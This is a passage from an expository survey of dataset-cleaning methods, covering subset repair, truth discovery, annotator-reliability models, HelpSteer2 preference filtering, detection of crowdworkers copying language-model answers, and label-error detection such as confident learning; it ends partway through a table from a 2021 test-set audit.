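Training a model usually requires a single cleaned dataset, so a cleaning method has to choose between equally good ways of resolving conflicts. Sun, Song and Yuan proposed choosing by density, keeping the records that lie closest to their neighbours, on the assumption that correct records resemble one another more than errors do.

Suppose a database has four records of the melting point of lead, which is about 327.5 °C.

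| Record | Melting point entered, in °C |
|---|---|
| A | 327 |
| B | 328 |
| C | 619 |
| D | 623 |

C and D are sound Fahrenheit measurements that someone entered as Celsius. The constraint allows two records for the same metal to differ by at most 5 degrees. A and B each conflict with both C and D, so the two minimal deletions are A and B or C and D. Both remove two records, so we cannot choose between them by counting.

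The density method gives each record a score of 1/(1 + distance to its nearest neighbour). Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero when two records are identical. A and B are 1 degree apart and score 0.5 each, for a total of 1. C and D are 4 degrees apart and score 0.2 each, for a total of 0.4. The method therefore keeps A and B, which is correct.

If whoever entered D had copied it from C, both records would be 619. They would score 1 each, for a total of 2, and the density method would delete the two correct records, because independent measurements of the same quantity vary slightly while copies of an error are identical.

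Zhao, Han and Wan (2026), in *Topology-Aware Subset Repair via Entropy-Guided Density and Graph Decomposition*, call a group of errors like this a dirty cluster. Their remedy is to count how many other records each record conflicts with, its conflict degree, and to combine that with density in a penalty:

$$\text{penalty}(t) = \frac{w_1}{\rho(t) + \varepsilon} + w_2 \, \text{CD}(t)$$

Here $\rho(t)$ is the density of record $t$, $\text{CD}(t)$ is its conflict degree, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ give more weight to whichever quantity varies more among these records. Records with high penalties are the first candidates for deletion.

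They illustrate this with a table of ten employees, in which experience should determine salary and position should determine allowance. Four wrong records share the same salary, so a density-based method would treat them as reliable. But they list different allowances for the same position, so each conflicts with five or six other records. The two correct records that the density-based method would delete conflict with only four.

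Conflict degree would not help in the lead example, because every record there conflicts with exactly two others. It works when the errors also break another rule, but copies of a whole record usually agree with one another on everything.

Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of their method with two density methods on nine datasets, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. On a table of football players and teams, their faster version scored 0.974 and the better density method scored 0.749. Their version also kept 98% of the correct records, while the density method kept 45%. On the other eight datasets, neither version beat the better density method by more than 0.001, and on some they scored slightly lower.

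Two of the datasets show that F1 can be a poor measure of how well a cleaner works. In the larger of two hospital tables, 9,597 of 10,000 records contain errors. One density method kept only 2.5% of the correct records and still scored 0.961, while deleting the entire table would have scored 0.979. In a table of films, 708 records are wrong but only 85 records conflict with any other. No method found more than 6% of the errors, because checking constraints only finds errors that violate them.

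### Rare records whose values fit together

Density-based methods can also fail when the errors don't form a cluster. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bill for June charges 259.38 for 287 units of electricity, and a bill for July charges the same amount for 405 units. This violates the constraint that using more must cost more, so one bill must be deleted. A density-based method deletes the July bill, because July was unusually hot and few other bills resemble it. But the July bill charges 0.64 per unit, in line with most of the others, while the June bill charges 0.90.

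Their method therefore uses the relations between values within a record. It estimates how differences in one column go with differences in the others by fitting regressions to records that break no constraint. When two records conflict, it favours the one that fits these relations better, even if few records resemble it. Sun, Song and Yuan, who proposed the density rule, also co-wrote this paper.

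Li and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with real errors, one of flight times from several sources and one of details about published articles. The table gives F1 scores.

| Rule for choosing what to delete | Flights | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deletions | 0.702 | 0.792 |
| Density | 0.798 | 0.799 |
| Learned relations between columns | 0.875 | 0.834 |

The gain over the density method is 0.077 on flights and 0.035 on articles. The same density method scored 0.958 on flights in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Both teams used 2,376 flight records, but Li and colleagues applied four constraints and Zhao and colleagues applied 21. The teams may also have prepared the data differently, but the choice of constraints could easily matter more than the rule for choosing among repairs.

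Li and colleagues also cite the objection that cleaning by frequency is unfair because it removes correct data for being rare. A possible answer is to constrain the repair. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2024) on repairs that must keep sensitive groups at set proportions, which means deleting more records. This prevents a group from shrinking relative to the others, but it does not ensure that the records kept from each group are the correct ones.

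### Estimating sources and values together

Subset repair, as described so far, ignores where a record came from. Truth discovery, a name that Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, uses that information. If one handbook is usually right and another is often wrong, the first should count for more when they disagree. But nobody knows in advance which handbook is reliable, so the method estimates the reliability of the sources and the true values together:

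1. Start by trusting all sources equally.
2. For each quantity, choose the value with the most weighted votes.
3. Rate each source by how often it gave the chosen values.
4. Convert these ratings into new weights, and repeat from step 2 until the results stop changing.

One common weight comes from probability theory. Suppose a source is right with probability $p$, and its errors fall evenly on $n$ possible wrong values. It gives a particular value with probability $p$ if that value is true, and with probability $(1-p)/n$ if another value is true. The weight of its vote is the logarithm of the ratio:

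$$w = \ln \frac{np}{1-p}$$

With ten possible wrong values, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 4.5, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 2.7. If two of the less accurate sources agree, their combined weight is 5.4, so their value is chosen over that of the more accurate source. This is reasonable if they reached the value independently, since they would seldom make the same mistake. If one copied the other, their combined weight should be only 2.7, and the more accurate source's value should be chosen.

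Copying also distorts estimates of reliability. For example, five handbooks might each list the melting points of the same ten metals. A and B are independent, and each has one error, on different metals. C has four errors on other metals, and D and E copied C. On those four metals, C, D and E outvote A and B by three to two, so the majority vote picks C's value for all ten metals and C appears to have no errors.

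| Handbook | Truly correct | Rated correct after one round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C, D and E | 60% | 100% |

In the next round, the copied handbooks have even more weight. Repeating the steps does not correct the mistake, because the ratings came from the mistaken votes.

In 2009, Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava proposed detecting copying through shared errors. Independent sources often agree on true values, because each quantity has only one, but they rarely agree on the same false value. If C and D were independent and each right 60% of the time, they would give the same wrong value for only 1.6% of quantities. The chance that they would share four or more such errors in ten quantities is about 1 in 80,000. But using this evidence requires knowing which values are false, and all four errors were accepted as true in the first round of voting. Checking even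 a few of the metals by experiment would expose the copying.

### Holding a value instead of deleting it

Copying is a practical worry for projects that use language models to extract data from scientific papers, since a paper may repeat a value or an error from an earlier one. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol for such projects, which they developed while building a database of electro-optic coefficients. These coefficients measure how strongly a voltage changes a crystal's effect on light.

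The protocol starts with the checks that take the least work. The first layer looks for missing fields and sources, and the second tests values against physical laws. Further layers compare independent papers and look for values that are unlikely under a trained model, and people review the most suspicious cases. The protocol records a reason for every value that it holds, repairs or rejects, so that someone can later reverse the decision.

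In the latest run, a language model extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers. The software accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187. The team checked 112 accepted values from three papers against a hand-made reference and found that 30 were defective. Simple further checks caught 21 of the 30, mostly by applying rules about which coefficients a crystal's symmetry allows to be non-zero. These rules work even when only one paper reports measurements of a material, because they don't involve comparing papers.

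In the team's benchmark with known errors, the combined checks caught 81% of the errors with a precision of 85%. A model trained on the cleaned data came within about 3% of the accuracy of one trained on error-free data. Without cleaning, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors, which matters because researchers searching a database for the best material start with the largest values.

Some apparent conflicts in the database may not be errors. An electro-optic coefficient depends on whether the crystal is clamped or free to deform, and papers often omit this. Two different values can then both be correct, but the records lack the information to show it. Manoj and colleagues conclude that once wrong numbers are under control, missing measurement conditions become the main limit on such a database. Holding a value at least leaves time to look for the missing condition.

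In *HUGO-CS*, Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) also have a person check outliers. Their dataset covers 4,383 experiments on cold spray, which builds up metal parts by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. Extracting the data from one article by hand took 91 minutes on average, so a language model did most of the extraction and people checked the articles most likely to contain errors.

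The outlier step first flags physically unreasonable values, such as a porosity near 100%. It then flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean for that property across the dataset. Finally, it compares each experiment with others on the same class of alloy and flags those more than two standard deviations from the centre. A limit of two would be unsafe for automatic deletion because it flags many correct values, but here a false alarm only means that someone spends time checking a correct value.

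The team manually reviewed 32 flagged articles and corrected or confirmed 128 experiments, added 54 that the model had missed and removed 13. Other flags were false alarms. In one, a sample of pure aluminium had stretched by 60.3% before breaking, when the average for its class was 4.7%. The original article confirmed the figure and attributed it to the experimenters stirring the metal with a rotating tool after spraying, so the team left the value unchanged.

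Price and colleagues also tried to exclude copied results by accepting experiments only from the article that first reported them. Their language model did not always follow this rule. In one article it extracted two strength measurements that summarised another team's earlier experiments. The numbers were correct, but a count of sources would have included the same experiments twice.

### Three assumptions behind these methods

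These methods rely to varying degrees on three assumptions that are less secure for human judgements.

Removing conflicting records assumes that there is one true value for each set of conditions. This assumption can fail for human judgements, because two annotators can give the same item different labels and both be right about what they prefer. Treating the annotator as one of the conditions would remove the conflict but usually leave a single label per condition, with nothing to compare it to.

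Annotators are not necessarily independent sources, even if they never see one another's labels. They read the same instructions and may have similar backgrounds, so they can share a misreading or a prejudice. When they do, five matching labels may provide little more evidence than one.

When a person's earlier and later labels conflict, which one is more useful depends on whether the dataset is meant to record past opinions or predict present ones. The later label may reflect a change of mind or just a different mood, and the earlier one may still accurately record what they thought at the time.

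## Filtering annotators and ratings by agreement

The standard way to judge annotators without an answer key assumes that every item has one true label. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced it for patient records, where some entries are wrong and nobody knows which. Truth discovery, which appeared in 2007, similarly alternates between estimating how reliable the sources are and estimating which values are true.

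### One hidden label and an error table for each annotator

The Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a table of how often she gives each answer for each true label. An annotator who is strict about hate speech might have this one:

| | Answers "hateful" | Answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 95% | 5% |
| Truly harmless | 40% | 60% |

The annotator is 12 times as likely to answer "harmless" when a comment is harmless as when it is hateful (60% against 5%). She is only 2.4 times as likely to answer "hateful" when a comment is hateful as when it is harmless. A majority vote would count both answers equally. Using the table corrects for her strictness, so her labels stay useful.

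If the tables are known, the probability of each possible true label follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{truth} = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j e_j(k, y_j)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, $y_j$ is annotator $j$'s answer, and $e_j(k, y_j)$ is the entry in the annotator's table for that answer when the true label is $k$. Multiplying the entries assumes that annotators make their errors independently.

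Suppose the true label is A as often as B, and three annotators who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time answer A, B and B. If the truth is A, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favor of A, a probability of 0.8, even though the majority answered B. It would take six annotators with 60% accuracy, all answering B, to outweigh the first annotator.

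In practice nobody knows the tables, so the algorithm estimates them along with the labels:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by comparing her answers with the current guesses.
3. Use the tables to recompute the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure, expectation-maximisation (EM), slow but sure. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but it can end at a solution that is not the best.

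*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues) compared six models of this kind on four datasets. Models that described annotators individually generally did better, but they could overfit when annotators had labelled few items. In one dataset, from an online game with four possible labels, each player's error table had 12 free numbers to estimate, and the median player had labelled 13 items. A common remedy is to pull each annotator's table towards the average for all annotators, most strongly for those who have given few labels.

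Two later models add other reasons for a wrong label. GLAD, from 2009, gives each item a difficulty. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta$ is the item's easiness. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, but only 55% of the time at an easiness of 0.1. A mistake on a hard item therefore counts little against her.

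MACE, from 2013, assumes that for each item an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the item and answers from habit. It estimates each annotator's competence, which is how often she gives the true label, and her habit, such as always clicking "no". Projects can use competence scores to weight labels, and some also use them to exclude annotators.

### Careful annotators with low scores

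All three models assume a single true label, so they count a lasting difference between one annotator and the rest as error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by writing label error as the sum of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. It also extends this framework to subjective tasks, where the true label may differ between annotators.

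The single-truth assumption can lead a project to remove careful annotators and keep careless ones. Suppose ten annotators carefully label comments as offensive or not, and two of them consistently hold a different view from the other eight, which changes their labels on 30% of the comments. The estimated true labels follow the eight, so the two dissenters score about 0.7, and a project that drops everyone below 0.75 removes both. An eleventh annotator who shares the majority view but carelessly mislabels a fifth of the comments scores 0.8 and stays.

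Collecting more labels does not help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise. The model also becomes far too confident about the contested comments, because it treats eight people with the same opinion as eight independent measurements of a fact. If those eight each have an estimated accuracy of 95% and the two who disagree each have 70%, the model gives odds of about three billion to one in favour of the majority's answer.

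*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that estimates separate true labels for majority and minority groups of annotators. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, it overestimates disagreement when there is very little and underestimates it when there is a lot.

Testing these filters on real spammers is difficult because most projects delete the spammers' labels. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found only two suitable datasets among the 22 they considered. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had been marked as spammers. They ranked everyone by MACE competence, by average kappa with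 the others, and by CrowdTruth, an agreement score that allows for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked people a few at a time.

On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Accuracy rises only when a filter removes more spammers than genuine annotators, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody, and they did best when they removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators, which is two to five people in a dataset with 19 spammers. With every method, removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators.

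The filters did poorly partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behaviour. Most of the spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and the recognisable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. Repeating one answer can produce a high agreement score. If 80% of comments are inoffensive, someone who always clicks "not offensive" matches the majority on 80% of them and passes the cutoff that removed the two careful dissenters. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, neither kappa nor CrowdTruth ever did better than removing nobody. MACE identified the spammers perfectly on one dataset and failed on the other.

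The results cover only two datasets, and the spammer labels may contain mistakes because they come from earlier researchers' checks. Still, the results support removing very few people based on their agreement scores alone.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference rule

Other projects keep the annotators and filter their ratings item by item. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), for example, three to five annotators compared each pair of answers in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 on a scale of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The team left out zero to discourage noncommittal ratings. Annotators could also mark both answers as invalid.

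The team processed the labels as follows:

1. Discard labels that mark both answers as invalid.
2. Keep the three ratings that are most similar to one another.
3. Drop the item if those three spread by more than two points.
4. Otherwise, average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Drop the item from the training data if the result is zero.

For example, an item rated [−3, −1, 2, 3] keeps the ratings −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the item is removed. Step 3 removed 10% of the items. Step 5 removed 22% of the remaining items, such as those rated [−1, −1, 1], leaving 7,118 preference pairs.

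The rule keeps an item exactly when its three retained ratings all favour the same answer. Three ratings on the same side of zero always lie within two points of each other, and their average never rounds to zero. Because the scale has no zero, three ratings on both sides can lie within two points only if they are all −1 or 1, and the average of any such mixture rounds to zero.

As a result, whether an item is kept depends on how many people rated it. An item rated [2, 3, −2] by three annotators is deleted. If two more annotators rate it 3 and −3, the closest three ratings are 2, 3 and 3, and the item enters the training data as a 3, meaning that the second answer is much better. The training label does not record that two of the five annotators preferred the first answer.

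Step 5 also removes a particular kind of disagreement. The guidelines told annotators to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference. Every item that step 5 removes has three retained ratings of "slightly better" that point in different directions. These are the cases where annotators followed the instruction and their preferences differed, although some may have been close to guessing. (What the discarded items actually contained is a separate question, which Zhang and colleagues examined in *Diverging Preferences*.)

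Filtering for unanimity also exaggerates the preferences that remain. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the longer answer in each of many similar pairs, and three annotators rate each pair. All three prefer the longer answer in 21.6% of pairs and the shorter one in 6.4%. The longer answer therefore wins in 77% of the pairs that the filter keeps, which triples the difference between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores from 0.41 to 1.22.

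### Agreement from coin tosses

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after they kept the three most similar ratings and dropped widely spread items, and 0.878 after they dropped the zeros. They conclude that "weeding out outlier annotations is an effective way to improve agreement". This is true, but removing outliers would improve agreement among any ratings, including meaningless ones.

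Suppose three annotators label answers by tossing coins instead of reading them, and the project keeps only unanimous items. Two of the eight possible outcomes are unanimous, so the project keeps about a quarter of the items. The annotators agree perfectly on these items, but the labels contain no information about the answers. If five annotators toss coins, at least three always match, so a project that keeps the three most similar labels for each item gets perfect agreement without dropping any items.

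The same calculation works for the full scale. If three annotators pick at random from the six ratings, there are 216 equally likely combinations. Step 3 leaves 60 of them and step 5 leaves 54. In those 54, all three ratings are on the same side of the scale. The average squared gap is 4/3 between two ratings of the same item and 28/3 between two ratings from different items. Weighted kappa is one minus the first average divided by the second, or about 0.86.

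| Stage | HelpSteer2-Preference | Three random raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 0.489 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After step 5 | 0.878 | 0.86 |

(If −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two, the last two figures for random raters are both about 0.77.)

The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that the real annotators were not guessing. After filtering, however, their kappa of 0.878 is barely distinguishable from that of guessing annotators after the same filtering, so the increase is not evidence that the labels became more accurate. The raw kappa is more informative because it depends on the annotators, and a project that publishes only the filtered kappa omits this information.

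Tests of models trained on the data are better evidence of quality. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known preferred answers. It ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. But as with the stopping-power network, a good result after filtering does not show that the filter helped.

HelpSteer3-Preference kept the rule with small changes. Wang and colleagues again took the three ratings that agreed most and dropped items where these differed by more than two points. They now also dropped an item if even one annotator marked both answers as invalid. The public release includes the items that round to zero, but they left these out of reward-model training. They attribute widely spread ratings to the task being too subjective or to annotators missing something important. These problems would call for different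 remedies, but the rule deletes the item in both cases.

A table in the HelpSteer3 paper compares its kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for the earlier dataset, but only the new figure includes items that round to zero. With those items included, the earlier dataset's kappa is 0.843, so the improvement is larger than the table suggests.

Leaving out the zeros also removes a larger share of the multilingual data than of the other data. One company supplied the annotators for the general, science and coding items, and their combined ratings cluster around −2 and 2. Another supplied the multilingual annotators, whose combined ratings peak near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

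### Attention checks

Attention checks test annotators without comparing them with one another. A check usually looks like an ordinary item, but its text specifies which answers to select, so anyone who reads it can pass regardless of their opinions.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used such checks in a study of German TikTok comments. Annotators answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment, whether it referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. The researchers included about ten checks per 100 items in the qualifying test and three per 100 in the main round, and required 80% accuracy. They removed one annotator who passed two of three checks. Someone clicking at random would pass a check a quarter of the time, so even three checks catch most random clickers. But with only three checks, a single miss means failure, so a careful annotator who makes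 mistakes on 5% of items has a 14% chance of failing.

A second annotator passed the checks but was removed anyway because her average kappa with the others on the second question was only 0.13. Passing the checks makes carelessness a less likely explanation. She may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as a negative portrayal. Asking her about a few of her labels could have revealed more.

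Larger projects also use checks during training. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, annotators first completed ten practice tasks. Each group started the real work only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests. The project mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but removed over 350 people who failed several checks.

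Many projects combine attention checks with agreement filters, but the filters undo some of the benefit of the checks. In a study reported in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), people rated explanations of a model's output. The researchers excluded participants who failed more than one check and those who gave every explanation the same score. The second rule catches spam that agreement scores miss. The researchers then dropped every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25. If four attentive people scored an explanation 2, 2, 5 and 5, it would exceed that limit and be dropped even though nobody failed a check.

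### Annotators who paste in a model's answers

A language model can read the instructions in an attention check and follow them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) treat this as part of a wider problem with crowdworkers' written answers. They surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected such answers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to be written by a model. The share who had received model-written answers is probably higher, since more experienced researchers reported them more often and others may not have looked.

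Among those 44, the most common signs were a style typical of language models and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 people. Only five used automated detectors, which are unreliable on paraphrased or partly human text. Nine had workers who simply told them. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste, but these hadn't stopped it. After finding suspect answers, 57% excluded them and 39% rejected the workers' submissions, so a false alarm can cost someone her pay. (Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

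A label chosen with a click has no writing style to examine, and checking agreement won't catch annotators who copy the same language model, because they agree with one another. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this case. The method has a language model label the items, then groups them by that label. Within each group, the score is how often an annotator's label matches a colleague's label on the same item, minus how often it matches the colleague's label on a different item.

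If half of the comments that the model calls toxic really are toxic, two annotators who each judge correctly 90% of the time will match on 82% of these comments. Their labels on two different comments match 50% of the time, so their score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. An annotator who copies the model labels every one of these comments toxic. She matches either of the first two half the time, whether their labels are for the same comment or different ones, so her score is zero.

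Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the annotators in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or usually gave the most common label. The table shows the average AUROC for distinguishing cheaters from the original annotators, with the bottom tenth percentile in brackets.

| Dataset | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | Score using model labels |
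|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxicity | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferences between answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

A value below 0.5 means the method tends to rank honest annotators below cheats. On the preference data, plain agreement and Dawid-Skene both fell below 0.5 in their worst tenth of trials. Dawid-Skene often did better than the new score when nobody copied a model, so the new score is mainly useful when some annotators might be copying.

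The method works less well if the project guesses wrong about which model the cheats are using, because labels from a different model remove less of the shared pattern. It also cannot distinguish annotators who copied the model from honest annotators whose judgements happen to match it, since both score near zero. The experiments used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, and honest matches should become more common as models get better at predicting human judgements.

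Annotators who are shown a model's suggestions can also drift towards its answers without cheating. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators made over 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not speed up the work. Grading the model against those labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some categories. An agreement filter would not flag such labels, and would be more likely to remove the annotators who had ignored the suggestions.

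## Finding wrong labels with a trained model

Comparing annotators with one another takes several labels per item, and many datasets have only one. A program can still check that single label by training a classifier on the dataset and comparing the label with the classifier's prediction. If an annotator labelled a comment toxic and the classifier gives it a 95% chance of being harmless, the label may be a slip. But classifiers make mistakes too, particularly on items unlike most of their training data. (For preference pairs, a reward model takes the place of the classifier.)

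### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to decide when a mismatch between a label and a classifier's prediction is large enough to act on. The method needs only the labels and the classifier's predicted probabilities. These probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier did not train on the item, because otherwise it could have memorised the label. The team used four-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into four parts, trained a classifier on three, used it to predict the fourth, and repeated this for each part.

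Suppose ten comments have these labels and probabilities.

| Comment | Given label | Probability of toxic | Probability of harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | toxic | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | toxic | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| D | toxic | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| E | toxic | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| F | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| G | harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| H | harmless | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| I | harmless | 0.60 | 0.40 |
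| J | harmless | 0.85 | 0.15 |

1. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the items with that label. For "toxic", the average over A to E is 0.72. For "harmless", the average over F to J is 0.65.
2. Find each comment's likely label, the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If none does, leave the comment out of the count.
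3. Count the comments by given label and likely label.
4. Prune the comments whose given and likely labels differ.

| | Likely toxic | Likely harmless | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given "toxic" | 4 | 1 (E) | 0 |
| Given "harmless" | 1 (J) | 3 | 1 (I) |

The method prunes E and J. A simpler rule that flagged every mismatch would also have flagged I, where the classifier gives "toxic" only a slightly higher probability. Separate thresholds also help when a classifier is overconfident about one class, because that class's threshold rises along with its probabilities.

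The table also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Five comments have the label "harmless" but only four were counted, so the method scales that row up from 1 and 3 to 1.25 and 3.75. This gives an estimate of 2.25 wrong labels out of ten. Other versions of the pruning step use these estimates to decide how many labels to remove from each class, and remove the least probable labels first.

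Training the classifiers takes nearly all the computing time, since the counting takes a single pass through the data. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the probabilities fall on the correct side of their thresholds and if mistakes depend only on an item's true class. Photos of leopards may be labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", for example, but every leopard photo must be equally likely to get each wrong label. Human judgements can violate this assumption, since a sarcastic comment is easier to mislabel than a plain insult. Chew and colleagues note that research on label noise often makes such assumptions because the causes of annotation errors are poorly understood. The tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, also favoured the method, because Northcutt's team created the errors by flipping labels at random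 according to class.

A mismatch can also expose overlapping categories. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so those labels are imprecise but true. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), which cleans ImageNet using a model's confidence, gives a similar example, an agaric labelled "mushroom".

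### Records of training

A neural network usually goes through its training data several times, in passes called epochs. It tends to learn patterns that many items share in the early epochs and to memorise exceptions later. A wrong label is usually an exception, so the probability the network assigns to it stays low for longer. Training-dynamics methods record this probability for each item's given label at every epoch.

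In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta and colleagues summarised these records by their average and standard deviation. Here are three invented comments, all labelled "toxic".

| Comment | Probability of "toxic", epochs 1 to 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Sarcastic compliment | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
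| Thank-you note | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The thank-you note has a low average and varies little, which suggests a wrong label. The sarcastic compliment varies much more, which suggests an ambiguous item. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that ambiguous items contributed the most to performance on data from other sources, so removing every item that is difficult for the model could reduce that performance.

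A cruder method flags items with a high loss, −ln(probability of the given label), in the early epochs. The thank-you note starts with a loss of 3.0 and the insult with 0.22. Pleiss and colleagues (2020) instead averaged each item's margin over the epochs. The margin is the model's raw score for the given label minus its highest score for any other. To choose a cutoff, they assigned some items to a made-up class, which guaranteed that those labels were wrong. They then flagged other items with similarly low margins.

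All these methods need only one ordinary training run, plus storage for one or two numbers per item in each epoch. They suit small classifiers better than large language models, which developers often fine-tune for only one or two epochs.

### Neighbours and influence

Nearest-neighbour checks can be done without any training. Each item's score is the share of its k nearest neighbours, by embedding distance, that have the same label. A comment labelled "harmless" scores 0.1 if nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "toxic". Most of the computation goes into embedding the items and finding their neighbours. Comparing every pair of 10,000 items means calculating about 50 million distances.

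The check depends on the embedding placing items with the same label near one another. Tests by Xiao and Fan suggest that many embeddings mix positive and negative film reviews together. A correct label might then match only half of a review's neighbours, and a wrong label would match about as many.

Influence functions estimate the damage that a label does. They take a trained model, its training data and a small set of trusted labels, and return the change in error on the trusted labels if one training item were missing. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to machine learning in 2017. For item $i$ among $n$, the estimated change is

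$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ is the rate at which a loss changes with the model's parameters. $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the item were removed. A negative $\Delta_i$ means removing the item should help.

Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts the same offensiveness rating for every joke. Its 100 training ratings average 4, so it predicts 4. The loss is half the squared error, so $H$ is 1. The loss on a trusted rating of 3 has gradient 4 − 3 = 1, and the loss on a training rating of 9 has gradient 4 − 9 = −5. Removing the 9 should therefore change the trusted loss by 1 × (−5)/100 = −0.05. Retraining without it changes the trusted loss by −0.049.

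If the trusted rating were 6 instead, the estimate would be (−2) × (−5)/100 = +0.10, and removing the 9 would make the model worse. Whoever labels the trusted set therefore decides which training labels count as harmful. That can protect a minority view, but only if people who hold that view help label the trusted set.

Influence functions usually require the most computation of these methods. For a model with a million parameters, $H$ has a trillion entries, so programs approximate it, and the approximations can be unreliable for deep networks. TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids $H$ by comparing gradients at several saved stages of training, but it still needs a gradient for every training item.

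### The 2021 audit of test sets

Label errors in test sets are a particular concern because researchers use those labels to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets. They showed flagged items to five crowdworkers each, who could choose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. On average across the datasets, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, and the team estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong.

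| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Label rejected | Majority for the classifier's label | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 18 | 32 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 598 |
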